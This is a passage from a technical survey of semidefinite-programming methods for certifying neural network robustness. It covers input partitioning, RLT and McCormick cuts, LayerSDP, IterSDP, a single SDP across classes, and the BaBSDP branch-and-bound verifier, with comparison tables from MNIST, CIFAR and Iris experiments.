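While verifiers based on linear bounds moved to GPUs, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, tried to shrink the SDP's relaxation gap by dividing the problem into pieces. Anderson, Ma and colleagues (2021) divided the set of allowed inputs and solved an SDP on each part. Their paper, *Towards Optimal Branching for Neural Network Robustness Certification*, was first called *Partition-Based Convex Relaxations*, and the journal version is *Towards Optimal Branching of Linear and Semidefinite Relaxations* (Anderson, Ma and colleagues, 2025). In *A Sequential Framework Towards an Exact SDP Verification of Neural Networks*, Ma and Sojoudi (2020) kept a single SDP and added cuts, which they found by dividing the range of a combination of neuron values.

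### Dividing the input set

The SDP keeps each input xᵢ between its limits lᵢ and uᵢ through a constraint on the matrix P:

P[xᵢ²] ≤ (lᵢ + uᵢ)P[xᵢ] − lᵢuᵢ

Subtracting the square of P[xᵢ] from both sides gives an equivalent form:

P[xᵢ²] − P[xᵢ]² ≤ (P[xᵢ] − lᵢ)(uᵢ − P[xᵢ])

The left side is zero for any true evaluation of the network, so it measures how far the relaxed solution is from a true evaluation. The right side is the largest departure the SDP allows, and it gets smaller when the limits move closer together. A matrix that satisfies the constraints on one part of the input set therefore also satisfies those on the whole set, so the SDP on a part cannot give a looser bound than the SDP on the whole. The overall bound is the worst of the bounds on the parts, so partitioning never loosens it. Anderson and colleagues proved this for one hidden layer and note that it also holds for deeper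 networks. A badly chosen partition may leave the bound unchanged.

To choose a good partition, they add up the departures of all the inputs and call the sum the rank-one gap:

g(P) = Σᵢ (P[xᵢ²] − P[xᵢ]²)

It is never negative, and it is zero whenever P has rank one. If it is zero, semidefiniteness also forces each entry P[xᵢzⱼ] to equal P[xᵢ] times P[zⱼ], and the ReLU constraints then allow only the network's true output. The rank-one gap depends on the SDP's solution, which in turn depends on the partition, so Anderson and colleagues minimise an upper limit on it instead. The product (P[xᵢ] − lᵢ)(uᵢ − P[xᵢ]) is largest at the midpoint of the interval, where it equals (uᵢ − lᵢ)²/4. The rank-one gap is therefore at most

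¼ Σᵢ (uᵢ − lᵢ)²

where, for a partition, each width is the largest that the input has on any part.

Suppose the verifier divides one input's range into p intervals. Because the intervals must cover the whole range, the widest is at least 1/p of the original width. Equal intervals are exactly that wide, so they minimise the limit, reducing the chosen input's term by a factor of p². A smaller limit does not guarantee a better bound, since the limit is positive even when the SDP is already exact.

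Anderson and colleagues use a second calculation to choose which input to divide. They rescale the network so that the absolute values of each hidden neuron's weights add up to 1. The SDP then keeps every neuron's relaxed output below q, the largest absolute value that any input can take. If the SDP's solution for the inputs is also close to the true one, the relaxation error is at most a constant times q. They therefore halve the input whose range reaches furthest from zero.

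This is a weak guarantee, because halving that input's range lowers q on only one of the two parts, and the overall bound depends on the worse part. If a second input reaches equally far from zero, q stays the same on both parts. The rule can also choose a split that barely lowers the limit on the rank-one gap. For example, if one input ranges from 0.8 to 1 and another from −0.5 to 0.5, the rule halves the first range, which lowers the limit only from 0.26 to 0.253. Halving the second would lower it to 0.073.

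Anderson and colleagues derived both the uniform split and the coordinate rule for networks with one hidden layer. A verifier can apply the rule unchanged to deeper networks, but the error bound it is based on no longer holds.

They divide the input set differently when they use a linear program. Each cut follows the surface where a first-layer neuron switches between inactive and active, so it amounts to a ReLU split. The rule for choosing which neurons to split favours those whose triangle relaxation is tall at s = 0, with more weight on those that affect the objective strongly. Choosing the best few neurons is NP-hard, so the rule minimises an upper bound on the error instead of the error itself.

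### What the partitioning tests found

Anderson and colleagues first tested a classifier with one hidden layer on Iris, a small dataset with four measurements per flower and three classes. They used ten inputs and set ε to 0.1. Splitting the linear program on the best neuron proved the network robust at all ten inputs, but the undivided program and splits on either of the other two neurons did not. The average time rose from 0.26 to 0.48 seconds.

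Anderson and colleagues tested the SDP on the same classifier and on a network with five inputs, five neurons and random weights. The SDP was tighter than the linear program, divided or not, and splitting an input's range in half made no visible difference. They attribute this to a 2020 theoretical result that the SDP is exact for one layer of ReLUs if certain conditions hold. These conditions can fail even on tiny networks, such as the earlier pair ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

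Larger random networks left more room for improvement. Anderson and colleagues took networks with a layer of 100 neurons followed by a layer of five, varied the number of inputs, and set ε to 0.5. The table gives the percentage by which one two-part split tightened each bound:

| Inputs | LP, normal weights | SDP, normal weights | LP, uniform weights | SDP, uniform weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
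| 5 | 7.10% | 11.85% | 8.31% | 3.44% |
| 10 | 6.07% | 1.98% | 0.00% | 5.47% |
| 20 | 5.68% | 0.02% | 0.86% | 1.06% |
| 40 | 1.16% | 0.49% | 5.71% | 0.74% |
| 80 | 5.98% | 0.02% | 7.14% | 0.84% |
| 100 | 0.42% | 0.03% | 3.37% | 0.51% |

Each figure comes from a single network, and the results for the linear program are erratic. For the SDP, the improvement from splitting almost disappears as the number of inputs grows, but the time still roughly doubles. With 100 inputs and normally distributed weights, splitting tightened the bound by 0.03% and raised the time from 5.0 to 10.5 seconds.

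The limit on the rank-one gap suggests why. It is nε² when each of n inputs has a range of width 2ε. Halving one input's range lowers the limit to (n − 0.75)ε², which is 15% lower with five inputs but only 0.75% lower with 100.

Another test kept five inputs and added hidden layers of ten neurons each. Here Anderson and colleagues maximise a score that is positive when the property fails, so a lower number is a tighter bound:

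| Hidden layers | LP bound | SDP bound | Improvement from splitting, LP | Improvement from splitting, SDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.16 | 4.70 | 30.79% | 1.12% |
| 2 | 46.29 | 2.42 | 3.03% | 19.94% |
| 3 | 627 | 36.3 | 0.00% | 5.31% |
| 4 | 5,229 | 180 | 0.00% | 6.93% |
| 5 | 37,626 | 629 | 0.00% | 10.68% |
| 6 | 326,744 | 3,245 | 0.00% | 6.00% |

The linear program relaxes each neuron separately, so its errors build up from layer to layer, and splitting a single first-layer neuron hardly affects them. Splitting the SDP continued to help, but with six layers, switching from the undivided linear program to the undivided SDP lowered the bound by 99%, and splitting the SDP lowered it by a further 6%. All the bounds stayed positive after splitting, so none would have proved a property.

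Based on these results, the 2021 version recommended split linear programs (LPs) for shallow, wide networks, on which SDPs take too long, and split SDPs for deep, narrow ones. The 2025 version still varies the number of inputs and layers to show where each method works best, and reports that branching significantly increased the share of test samples certified on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a breast cancer dataset. For large, deep networks, Anderson and colleagues extended the LP splitting rule to several layers, and it performed about as well as earlier branching heuristics. In practice, splitting inputs seems to suit SDPs when the network has few inputs and is small enough that the SDP can be solved repeatedly.

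### Turning a missing condition into cuts

Ma and Sojoudi start from the condition that makes the exact problem non-convex. Let t be any weighted sum of inputs and neuron outputs. Both P[t] and P[t²] are linear in the entries of P, and a true evaluation of the network gives P[t²] = P[t]². Semidefiniteness enforces P[t²] ≥ P[t]². The reverse inequality, P[t²] ≤ P[t]², describes the region below a parabola, which is not convex, so an SDP cannot include it directly.

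If t lies between l and u, a straight line between the ends of the parabola gives a convex substitute:

P[t²] ≤ (l + u)P[t] − lu

The line's constraint has the same form as the SDP's constraint on each input. At the midpoint of [l, u], the line is (u − l)²/4 above the parabola. Dividing the interval into Q pieces gives each piece its own line, closer to the parabola, and every true evaluation satisfies the constraint for the piece that contains it. Ma and Sojoudi proved that equal pieces minimise the total area between the lines and the parabola.

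A solution now has to satisfy the condition for at least one piece. This requirement is called a disjunction, and it is still not convex. Branch-and-bound would solve a separate SDP for each piece. Disjunctive programming instead looks for one linear inequality that holds on every piece and adds it to the original SDP as a cut.

A small example shows the difficulty. Suppose t lies between −1 and 1 and its range is split at zero. The condition on the left piece is P[t²] ≤ −P[t], and the condition on the right piece is P[t²] ≤ P[t]. A relaxed solution with (P[t], P[t²]) = (0, 1) violates both conditions, but it lies halfway between (−1, 1) and (1, 1), each of which satisfies the condition for its own piece. No linear inequality in these two quantities can keep both points and exclude the one between them. To exclude it, a cut must also use the relaxation's other constraints, which connect t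 to the rest of the network.

Ma and Sojoudi find such a cut by solving a linear program. The program selects the inequality that the current solution violates most, among those that can be derived on every piece by combining the available linear constraints with non-negative multipliers. A negative optimum gives a valid cut that excludes the current solution. Otherwise, this disjunction yields no such cut, and a finer division may be necessary.

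The full method works in rounds. It solves the SDP and uses eigenvectors to find the combinations t for which P[t²] exceeds P[t]² by the most. For each combination, it solves two more SDPs to find l and u, then runs the linear program that searches for a cut. After adding all the cuts it has found, it solves the main SDP again. (Ma and Sojoudi chose this approach after proving that the basic SDP already implies the one new RLT cut they considered.)

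The bound never loosens from one round to the next, because the SDP keeps all earlier cuts. Ma and Sojoudi proved that the bound converges to the exact optimum as the number of rounds and the number of pieces both go to infinity. This guarantee is weaker than that of branch-and-bound on ReLUs, which finishes after a finite number of splits.

### What the cuts cost

Ma and Sojoudi also tested their method on Iris classifiers, with up to ten rounds per problem. They set ε to 0.15 for the networks with five and ten hidden layers, and to 0.075 for those with fifteen:

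| Hidden layers | Pieces | Inputs certified, SDP alone | Inputs certified, with cuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 5 | 0% | 80% |
| 15 | 5 | 0% | 60% |
| 15 | 20 | 0% | 100% |

The cuts made a large difference on the deeper networks, though Ma and Sojoudi plot bounds for only five inputs per network. Splitting into more pieces also helped, as expected from the theory.

They also measured a version of the rank-one gap that includes the neurons as well as the inputs. With ten hidden layers, the cuts reduced this gap from 31.15 to 27.09. An alternative method, which adds a penalty to the objective to favour lower-rank solutions, reduced it to 20.42 but certified no inputs. A solution closer to rank one therefore does not always come with a bound tight enough to prove the property.

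On the ten-layer network, the method took 143 to 166 seconds per input, and about 60% of that time was spent solving the linear programs that generate cuts. This is a long time for a classifier with four input variables. β-CROWN, at its speed on the Base network, could examine about 300,000 branches in 150 seconds. The hardware and the problems differ, but the cuts would have to eliminate a very large number of branches for the method to compete.

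The linear programs also grow quickly, because each cut can have a coefficient for every entry of the matrix. For an MNIST network with 784 pixels and 500 hidden neurons, the matrix has more than 1.6 million entries. Ma and Sojoudi suggest that specialised solvers could exploit the many zeros in these programs. They acknowledge that the method takes exponential time in the worst case.

### Splitting inputs or splitting ReLUs

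Splitting an input slightly narrows the ranges of many neurons, while splitting a ReLU completely removes the relaxation error of one neuron. Which works better depends largely on the number of inputs.

If a first-layer neuron has n inputs with equal ranges and weights of equal size, halving the range of one input narrows the neuron's range by a fraction 1/(2n). With five inputs this is 10%, and the same split also narrows the ranges of the other neurons. With 784 pixels it is less than 0.1%. Halving every input once creates 32 parts with five inputs and about 10²³⁶ with 784.

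ReLU splits do not weaken in this way, and the number needed along a path is at most the number of unstable neurons, regardless of how many inputs the network has. Input splitting has no such limit because its relaxation error disappears only as the parts shrink, so proving a property that holds by a small margin may require very small parts.

Input splitting can still be the better choice when a network has few inputs and many neurons, as Bunel and colleagues found on the ACAS Xu networks, which have five inputs and 300 ReLUs. A third option is to split the problem along combinations of neuron values, like those in Ma and Sojoudi's cuts. Lan, Brückner and Lomuscio later combined eigenvector-based constraints with branch-and-bound in *A Semidefinite Relaxation Based Branch-and-Bound Method for Tight Neural Network Verification*.

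Anderson and colleagues split ReLUs in the linear program and inputs in the SDP, so their tests give only indirect evidence on this choice. With 80 inputs, the ReLU splits tightened the linear bounds by 6% to 7%, and the input splits tightened the semidefinite bounds by less than 1%. The dimension argument predicts such a difference, but the linear bounds were also much looser to begin with, which left more room for improvement. A fair comparison would apply both kinds of split to the same SDP.

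## Adding linear cuts to semidefinite relaxations, 2021 to 2026

Instead of splitting a problem, which means solving more SDPs, a verifier can tighten a single SDP with cuts. Ma and Sojoudi had to solve a linear program to find each of their cuts, but many others follow directly from the preactivation bounds, without any search. Choosing among them is hard because a network with 800 hidden neurons can have several hundred thousand such cuts, and each one added makes the SDP slower to solve.

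### LayerSDP

In *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Layer-based Semidefinite Relaxations and Linear Cuts*, Batten, Kouvaros and colleagues (2021) aim to fix two weaknesses of the original SDP. One is that it is loose on single neurons, even stable ones. If a neuron's input s lies between 0 and 2, the neuron is always active and outputs exactly 1 at s = 1, but the SDP allows any output up to about 1.21. This looseness also matters in practice. On an MNIST network with two hidden layers of 64 neurons, the original SDP verified fewer images than the linear program at ε = 0.03, 0.035 and 0.04, and took longer.

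The remedy is to add the upper side of the triangle to the SDP:

P[z] ≤ u(P[s] − l)/(u − l)

Here P[s] stands for w·P[x] + b, so the cut is linear in the matrix entries, and there is one cut per unstable neuron. For a neuron that is always active, the cut is P[z] ≤ P[s], which makes the relaxed output exact. For a neuron that is always inactive, the cut is P[z] ≤ 0, and the verifier can delete the neuron's row and column from the matrix. The resulting bound is at least as tight as the bounds from the original SDP and the triangle relaxation.

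Brown and colleagues show that the cut is sometimes redundant. For the earlier neuron, whose input lies between −1 and 3, the SDP's limit of 1.62 at s = 1 applies when P[s²] is as large as 5. If constraints elsewhere in the network keep P[s²] down to 2, the SDP's limit falls to 1.21, which is already below the triangle's 1.5.

The other weakness is the size of the matrix. Each layer depends only on the one before it, so the ReLU equations contain no products of values from non-adjacent layers. LayerSDP therefore uses a separate matrix for each pair of adjacent layers. Neighbouring matrices share one layer, and the entries for that layer must be equal in both. Batten and colleagues proved that this gives the same bound as one large matrix with the same cuts. For an MNIST network with eight hidden layers of 100 neurons, LayerSDP replaces a single matrix of 1,585 rows with one of 885 rows and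 seven of 201. Any further cuts can only use products within a layer or between adjacent layers, because the smaller matrices contain no others.

Batten and colleagues tested four deep networks on the first 100 MNIST test images. The names give the number of layers, including the output layer, and the number of neurons per hidden layer. The column for attacks gives the highest verified accuracy that any method could reach, and times are per image:

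| Network | Attacks | Triangle LP | LayerSDP | LayerSDP time | Original SDP time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6×100 | 91% | 21% | 75% | 545 s | 2,456 s |
| 9×100 | 86% | 18% | 35% | 470 s | 2,386 s |
| 6×200 | 96% | 30% | 92% | 2,133 s | 16,030 s |
| 9×200 | 91% | 27% | 42% | 1,874 s | 19,698 s |

LayerSDP was four to eleven times as fast as the original SDP. On the six-layer networks it verified far more images than any linear method in the comparison, but on the nine-layer networks it verified fewer than the tightened linear relaxation from *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited*, which had verified 38.4% and 52.8%.

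A faster variant requires neighbouring matrices to agree on the neuron values but not on the products. On 6×100, no longer sharing the products cut the time from 545 to 31 seconds, but verified accuracy fell from 75% to 24%, barely above the linear program's.

### Multiplying two inequalities

The triangle cut limits the neuron values P[z] and leaves the products alone. The reformulation-linearisation technique (RLT) produces cuts on the products. Suppose x ≥ l and z ≥ m. Both x − l and z − m are then non-negative, and so is their product:

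(x − l)(z − m) ≥ 0

Multiplying out and replacing each product by its matrix entry gives

P[xz] ≥ m·P[x] + l·P[z] − lm

This inequality is linear in P, and every true evaluation satisfies it. Replacing one of the lower limits with an upper limit gives an upper bound on P[xz] in the same way.

A single neuron with two inputs shows the effect. Let z = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), with both inputs between 0 and 1, and consider relaxed solutions in which P[x₁] and P[x₂] are both 0.2. The real network outputs 0 at that point. Any convex relaxation must allow outputs up to 0.2, because it must include averages of evaluations at different inputs. The triangle relaxation allows outputs up to 0.5, and LayerSDP allows outputs up to 0.4.

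The LayerSDP solution that reaches 0.4 has P[x₁z] = 0.24, P[x₂z] = −0.08 and P[z²] = 0.32. These entries satisfy the ReLU equation, since 0.24 + 0.08 = 0.32. But multiplying x₂ ≥ 0 by z ≥ 0 gives the cut P[x₂z] ≥ 0, which excludes this solution and lowers the largest possible output to about 0.32.

### Adding the cuts in rounds

Lan, Zheng and Lomuscio (2022), in *Tight Neural Network Verification via Semidefinite Relaxations and Linear Reformulations*, added linear cuts to LayerSDP and called the result RLT-SDP. They worked out which products of existing inequalities give new constraints and which the SDP already implies. Even without the redundant cuts, two adjacent layers of 100 neurons each have 30,000 cuts on products between the layers and 19,800 on products within the second layer.

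RLT-SDP uses only the cuts between layers, because the network's weights can be used to estimate which of them matter. In a neuron's ReLU equation, each entry P[xz] is multiplied by the weight on x, so an error in that entry has more effect when the weight is large. For every neuron, the verifier sorts the previous layer's values by the absolute value of their weights. It adds the cuts for the first 10% of the list and solves the SDP. If the bound is not positive, it extends the selection to 20% and solves again. The second selection contains the first, so the bound cannot get looser. The verifier does not check which cuts the current solution violates.

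Lan and colleagues chose 20% based on tests on random networks with four to ten hidden layers of 15 neurons. They raised the share of cuts from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points. The first 20% brought most of the improvement, and after that each step added more time and tightened the relaxation by less.

On the trained MNIST networks, they ran both methods with two kinds of preactivation bounds: interval arithmetic, and a tighter symbolic method that passes linear functions through the layers. The times are for interval bounds:

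| Network | LayerSDP, interval | RLT-SDP, interval | LayerSDP, symbolic | RLT-SDP, symbolic | LayerSDP time | RLT-SDP time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6×100 | 60% | 82% | 75% | 90% | 1,900 s | 3,297 s |
| 9×100 | 22% | 56% | 35% | 70% | 7,119 s | 10,800 s |

The first of the two gains mentioned in the paper's abstract, from 35% to 70% on a network of about 1,000 neurons, is the 9×100 result with symbolic bounds. Both methods used the same preactivation bounds, so the improvement comes from the cuts. The published figure for β-CROWN on this network was 62%.

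The second gain, from 0% to 82% on a network of about 10,000 neurons, is much weaker evidence that the cuts help. The 0% is the linear program's result. The same table lists 80% for interval arithmetic, taken from an earlier publication, though a later re-run by the same team gave only 10%. In 2023, the team ran LayerSDP on this network with tighter preactivation bounds and verified 83% without any RLT cuts.

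### One extra condition per matrix

The team's follow-up, *Iteratively Enhanced Semidefinite Relaxations for Efficient Neural Network Verification* (Lan, Zheng and Lomuscio, 2023), returns to the condition that Ma and Sojoudi had tried to restore, P[t²] = P[t]² for a weighted sum t, instead of selecting RLT cuts. Its method, IterSDP, imposes the condition once for each layer matrix and chooses t using the neurons that are always active, whereas Ma and Sojoudi used eigenvectors.

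For such a neuron, the difference w·x + b − z is zero in every true evaluation. IterSDP sums these differences over all the active neurons in a layer and adds 1 to get t, so a true evaluation gives t = 1 and t² = 1. LayerSDP already forces P[t] = 1 but allows P[t²] to be larger than 1, which the new condition forbids. For the last pair of layers, t also includes the margin, which is unknown in advance. The condition then involves the square of an unknown, which makes the problem non-convex.

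IterSDP handles this by guessing the margin and raising the guess step by step. The first guess m is LayerSDP's bound. The verifier then solves an SDP of about the same size, which minimises the total violation of the new conditions. For the last pair, the violation is

P[t²] − 2m·P[t] + m²

Let m* be the smallest margin that satisfies all the new conditions exactly. The solution with margin m* has a violation of (m* − m)², so the smallest violation V is no larger than that. The new guess m + √V therefore cannot exceed m* and is still a valid lower bound for the verification problem. The verifier repeats this until the bound is positive or the violation is close to zero. It skips these steps if LayerSDP has already proved the property.

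Lan and colleagues compared the method with LayerSDP and β-CROWN on 100 images per network:

| Network | LayerSDP | IterSDP | β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6×100 | 75%, 1,414 s | 83%, 3,749 s | 78%, 238 s |
| 9×100 | 35%, 446 s | 47%, 625 s | 69%, 461 s |
| 6×200 | 92%, 3,180 s | 94%, 5,597 s | 84%, 190 s |

On the six-layer networks, IterSDP verified more images than β-CROWN but took 16 to 29 times as long. On 9×100 it was slower and verified far fewer images. RLT-SDP, which adds thousands of simple cuts, had already verified 90% of images on 6×100 and 70% on 9×100. This was more than IterSDP verified with one well-chosen condition per matrix, although the two papers computed their preactivation bounds differently. A verifier could add RLT cuts to the SDPs that IterSDP solves.

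### Making every product non-negative

In the two-input neuron example, LayerSDP's constraints do not imply the cut P[x₁x₂] ≥ 0, although the 2022 paper leaves it out of the RLT-SDP cuts on the grounds that they do. Neither input can be negative, yet P[x₁x₂] is −0.12 in the LayerSDP solution that allowed an output of 0.4. With the cut P[x₂z] ≥ 0 already in place, adding P[x₁x₂] ≥ 0 lowers the largest output from about 0.32 to 0.3.

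Experiments by Brown and colleagues suggest that such cuts are important. Their relaxation splits each neuron's input into a positive and a negative part, so that all its variables are non-negative, and it requires every entry of the matrix to be non-negative. It also includes a squared version of each linear equation in the network, much as IterSDP does for sums of active neurons. Multiplying further pairs of the relaxation's linear inequalities then gives no new constraints. On 100 random networks with two inputs and ten hidden neurons, the relaxation was often exact, while the typical gap of LayerSDP's formulation was orders of magnitude larger. When the matrix entries were not required to be non-negative, the relative error was at least 243.

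This relaxation needs a larger matrix and an inequality for every entry. Zhang, Papalia and colleagues (2026), in *(DNN)^2*, reduce the work by writing the matrix as YYᵀ, where Y has only two columns. The number of unknowns grows linearly with the number of neurons instead of quadratically. However, the new problem is not convex, so a solver may stop at a local minimum. The value at that minimum is a valid lower bound only if a separate calculation proves that the minimum is global.

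On small random networks, the method usually matched the exact answer, and the relaxation was exact in all but two cases. Checking for a global minimum still requires solving an SDP as large as the original, so the complete procedure does not yet save time. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether the relaxation stays this tight on larger, trained networks.

### One SDP for all classes

All these methods solve a separate SDP for each rival class that the preactivation bounds cannot rule out. On CIFAR-100, a dataset with 100 classes, an image may need 99 SDPs. *Fast SDP certification of neural networks* (Boyer, Rambour and colleagues, 2026) combines these SDPs into one.

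Their model has a binary variable rⱼ for each rival class j, and exactly one of these variables equals 1. If y is the score of the correct class and yⱼ the score of class j, the model minimises

y − Σⱼ rⱼyⱼ

The minimum is attained at the rival with the highest score, so it equals the smallest of the separate minima. The products of rⱼ with the last hidden layer become entries of the last layer's matrix.

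An SDP cannot require rⱼ to be 0 or 1. It can include the equation P[rⱼ²] = P[rⱼ], but this allows any value of P[rⱼ] from 0 to 1. A relaxed solution can therefore select half of one class and half of another, which may leave the bound negative even when the property holds. Because Boyer and colleagues do not branch on these variables or on the ReLUs, their verifier is incomplete.

Several kinds of cuts limit the damage. McCormick cuts are RLT cuts for a product of two bounded variables. For r between 0 and 1 and a value z between 0 and U, they are

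rz ≥ 0,  rz ≥ z − U(1 − r),  rz ≤ U·r,  rz ≤ z

The McCormick cuts force rz to be 0 when r is 0 and to equal z when r is 1. They also tighten the relaxation when P[r] is between 0 and 1. For example, if P[r] = 0.5, P[z] = 0.2 and U = 1, semidefiniteness and the range constraints allow P[rz] to reach 0.3, which is more than P[z]. The cut P[rz] ≤ P[z] lowers this limit to 0.2.

Other cuts compare pairs of classes. No two rival classes can both be selected, so P[rⱼrₖ] = 0. The selected class must also have the highest score among the rivals, which gives

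rⱼyⱼ ≥ yₖ − (1 − rⱼ)Uₖ

where Uₖ is an upper limit on yₖ. If rⱼ = 1, this becomes yⱼ ≥ yₖ. If rⱼ = 0, it only repeats that yₖ is at most Uₖ.

The verifier also makes the matrices smaller by removing stable neurons. Deleting inactive ones does not change the bound. An active neuron is a linear function of the previous layer, so the verifier can substitute that function wherever the neuron appears. The next layer's ReLU equation then contains products of neurons in non-adjacent layers, and no layer matrix has entries for them. Boyer and colleagues replace these products with McCormick limits, which turns the equation into looser inequalities.

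They compared three methods on two MNIST networks with ten images per class, and on a CIFAR-100 network with ten images per class. They retrained the networks, so the results are not directly comparable with the earlier tables. The figures are the number of correctly classified images that each method certified and the average time per image over all classes:

| Network | LayerSDP | LayerSDP with 10% of RLT cuts | One SDP for all classes |
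|---|---|---|---|
| 9×100 (MNIST) | 41 of 96, 559 s | 41 of 96, 3,699 s | 25 of 96, 5,896 s |
| 9×200 (MNIST) | 56 of 100, 906 s | 56 of 100, 12,184 s | 71 of 100, 5,054 s |
| CIFAR-100 network | 72,136 s for one image | 92,776 s for one image | 121 of 139, 2,091 s |

With 100 classes, the new method is clearly faster, taking about 35 minutes per image instead of 20 hours or more, although that network classified only 139 of the 1,000 images correctly and ε was 0.001. With ten classes, the results are mixed. On 9×200, the new method certified the most images but took more than five times as long as LayerSDP. On 9×100, it was the slowest of the three methods and certified the fewest images, even though it included all the RLT cuts. Boyer and colleagues found that removing active neurons reduced its certification rate on this network more than it reduced the other methods' rates, because of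 the looser inequalities.

A separate test used networks trained on 5, 20, 50 and 67 classes from three merged image datasets. As the number of classes grew, the time for the single SDP stayed roughly constant, while the time for one SDP per class rose steeply.

### What the cuts cost

The 2022 and 2026 experiments gave conflicting results on whether RLT cuts are worth the extra solving time. In the tests by Lan and colleagues, the cuts increased solving time on 9×100 by about half and doubled verified accuracy with symbolic bounds. In the tests by Boyer and colleagues, they made the solver 6.6 times as slow on 9×100 and 13 times as slow on 9×200, without certifying any additional images.

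Part of the disagreement about time comes from the baseline. LayerSDP took 7,119 seconds per image on 9×100 in the 2022 tests, compared with 470 seconds in its original paper. Lan and colleagues explain that they omitted two steps that speed up the original software, and they also timed LayerSDP with interval bounds. The slow baseline makes the extra time for the cuts look small. The difference in certified images is harder to explain. Boyer and colleagues took their preactivation bounds from α,β-CROWN, and tight bounds may leave less for the cuts to remove, but the cuts also helped in 2022 with symbolic bounds. The 2022 tests went up to 20% of the cuts instead of 10%, and the networks were trained separately.

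The cuts slow the solver so much because there are so many of them. For 9×100, the cuts between layers alone number 445,200 before any neurons are removed, and more than half of them involve the 784 input pixels. Even 10% of them would add about 44,000 constraints, and the work for each step of a standard SDP solver can grow with the cube of the number of constraints. Removing neurons shrinks the matrices and eliminates the cuts that involve those neurons. In tests by Boyer and colleagues, removing active neurons as well as inactive ones reduced the solving time of LayerSDP with RLT cuts by more than half.

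This saving could be larger inside branch-and-bound, because more neurons are stable further down the tree and the SDPs there would be smaller. Boyer and colleagues suggest using their relaxation this way but have not yet built a verifier that does so.

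## A verifier that solves a semidefinite program at every node, 2023

Lan and colleagues presented BaBSDP, a verifier that solves an SDP at every branch-and-bound node, in February 2023. This was three years before Boyer and colleagues suggested using their own relaxation inside branch-and-bound. BaBSDP adds one constraint per neuron to LayerSDP, the relaxation with a separate matrix for each pair of adjacent layers, and then splits the quantities in those constraints. Anderson and colleagues had instead split inputs in their SDP, and β-CROWN splits ReLUs.

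### One negative eigenvalue per neuron

For a neuron with inputs x from the previous layer, weights w, bias b and output z, the ReLU equation is z(z − w·x − b) = 0. Its quadratic part is z² − z(w·x). The symmetric matrix for this expression has a 1 on the diagonal for z, −w/2 in the entries that pair z with x, and zeros elsewhere.

This matrix has at most one negative eigenvalue. Two negative eigenvalues would make the quadratic part negative everywhere on some plane except at the origin. But every plane through the origin contains a line on which z = 0, and there the quadratic part is zero. Lan and colleagues prove the same result with Cauchy's interlacing theorem, which relates the eigenvalues of a matrix to those of a smaller block inside it. The two non-zero eigenvalues also have a closed form:

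(1 ± √(1 + ‖w‖²))/2

where ‖w‖ is the Euclidean length of the weight vector. One is always positive, and the other is negative unless all the weights are zero.

For the simplest neuron, z = ReLU(x), the eigenvalues are 1.21 and −0.21, and the quadratic part splits into two squares:

z² − xz = 1.21r² − 0.21t²

with r = 0.92z − 0.38x and t = 0.92x + 0.38z. The coefficients of r and t come from the two eigenvectors.

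Only the square with the negative coefficient causes trouble. Semidefiniteness guarantees that P[r²] ≥ P[r]². Suppose that P[t²] = P[t]² held as well. Then

1.21P[r]² − 0.21P[t]² ≤ 1.21P[r²] − 0.21P[t²] = 0

The left side equals P[z](P[z] − P[x]), so this product is zero or negative. The SDP's linear constraints already make both factors non-negative, so one of them must be zero, and the relaxed output is what the ReLU would give.

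The argument works for any neuron. If μ is the absolute value of the negative eigenvalue and s the neuron's input, then

P[z](P[z] − P[s]) ≤ μ(P[t²] − P[t]²)

One condition per neuron, P[t²] = P[t]², is therefore enough to close the relaxation gap, as Lan and colleagues proved. (The paper writes the condition as s = t², with s for the matrix entry P[t²] and not for the neuron's input.)

Researchers had already used negative eigenvectors to guide branch-and-bound in general quadratic optimisation. This approach works best when a few eigenvectors account for most of the gap. In a neural network, each neuron contributes its own negative eigenvector, so the 9×100 network has up to 800.

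### The chord on an interval

BaBSDP relaxes the condition P[t²] = P[t]² with the same straight line as Ma and Sojoudi, the chord between the ends of the parabola on [l, u]:

P[t²] ≤ (l + u)P[t] − lu

Ma and Sojoudi took their sums t from the eigenvectors of the current solution. In BaBSDP, the sums depend only on the network's weights, so they stay the same throughout the search.

Lan and colleagues illustrate the chord with an interval from −1 to 2. Halving it at 0.5 replaces one chord with two shorter ones:

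| Interval for t | Upper limit on P[t²] | Largest possible P[t²] − P[t]² |
|---|---|---|
| −1 to 2 | P[t] + 2 | 2.25 |
| −1 to 0.5 | −0.5P[t] + 0.5 | 0.5625 |
| 0.5 to 2 | 2.5P[t] − 1 | 0.5625 |

Suppose the SDP returns P[t] = 0.2 and P[t²] = 1.8. A true evaluation at t = 0.2 has t² = 0.04, so the violation is 1.76. The full interval allows this solution because its upper limit on P[t²] is 2.2 when P[t] = 0.2. After the split, the limit is 0.4 in the left half and −0.5 in the right half, so both children exclude the solution. No semidefinite matrix can satisfy the negative limit. In general, halving an interval cuts the largest possible violation to a quarter.

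Before any split, a verifier that included every RLT cut would gain nothing from the chords. BaBSDP computes l and u from the separate limits on each value in t, so the differences t − l and u − t are weighted sums of distances from those limits, and multiplying them out gives a sum of ordinary RLT products. But a network like 9×100 has far more RLT cuts than chords. After a split, the new limits on t no longer follow from the separate limits on each value, so the chord can exclude solutions that all the original RLT cuts allow.

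### The search, step by step

BaBSDP first runs a bound propagation method to get limits on every neuron, then finds the negative eigenvectors and an interval for each t. It solves the SDP with all the chords and stops if the bound is positive. Otherwise, it repeats four steps:

1. Take the node with the lowest bound out of the pool. If that bound is positive, the property holds and the search ends.
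2. For every neuron, compute the weighted violation μ(P[t²] − P[t]²) at the node's solution, and pick the neuron with the largest value.
3. Halve that neuron's interval for t at its midpoint.
4. Solve one SDP for each half, and add the feasible ones to the pool with their bounds.

Lan and colleagues proved that the resulting bound is never looser than LayerSDP's and never exceeds the true minimum.

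With the weight μ in the second step, the rule compares errors in the ReLU equations themselves, because the weighted violation is the upper limit on P[z](P[z] − P[s]) derived above. For weight vectors of length 1 and 2, μ is 0.21 and 0.62, so the rule favours neurons with large weights. Unlike BaBSR in linear verifiers, it does not take into account how strongly a neuron affects the margin, so the verifier can solve two SDPs for a neuron whose error hardly changes the bound. Lan and colleagues call their choice locally optimal and leave finding the best overall choice to other research.

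### Halving an interval and splitting a ReLU

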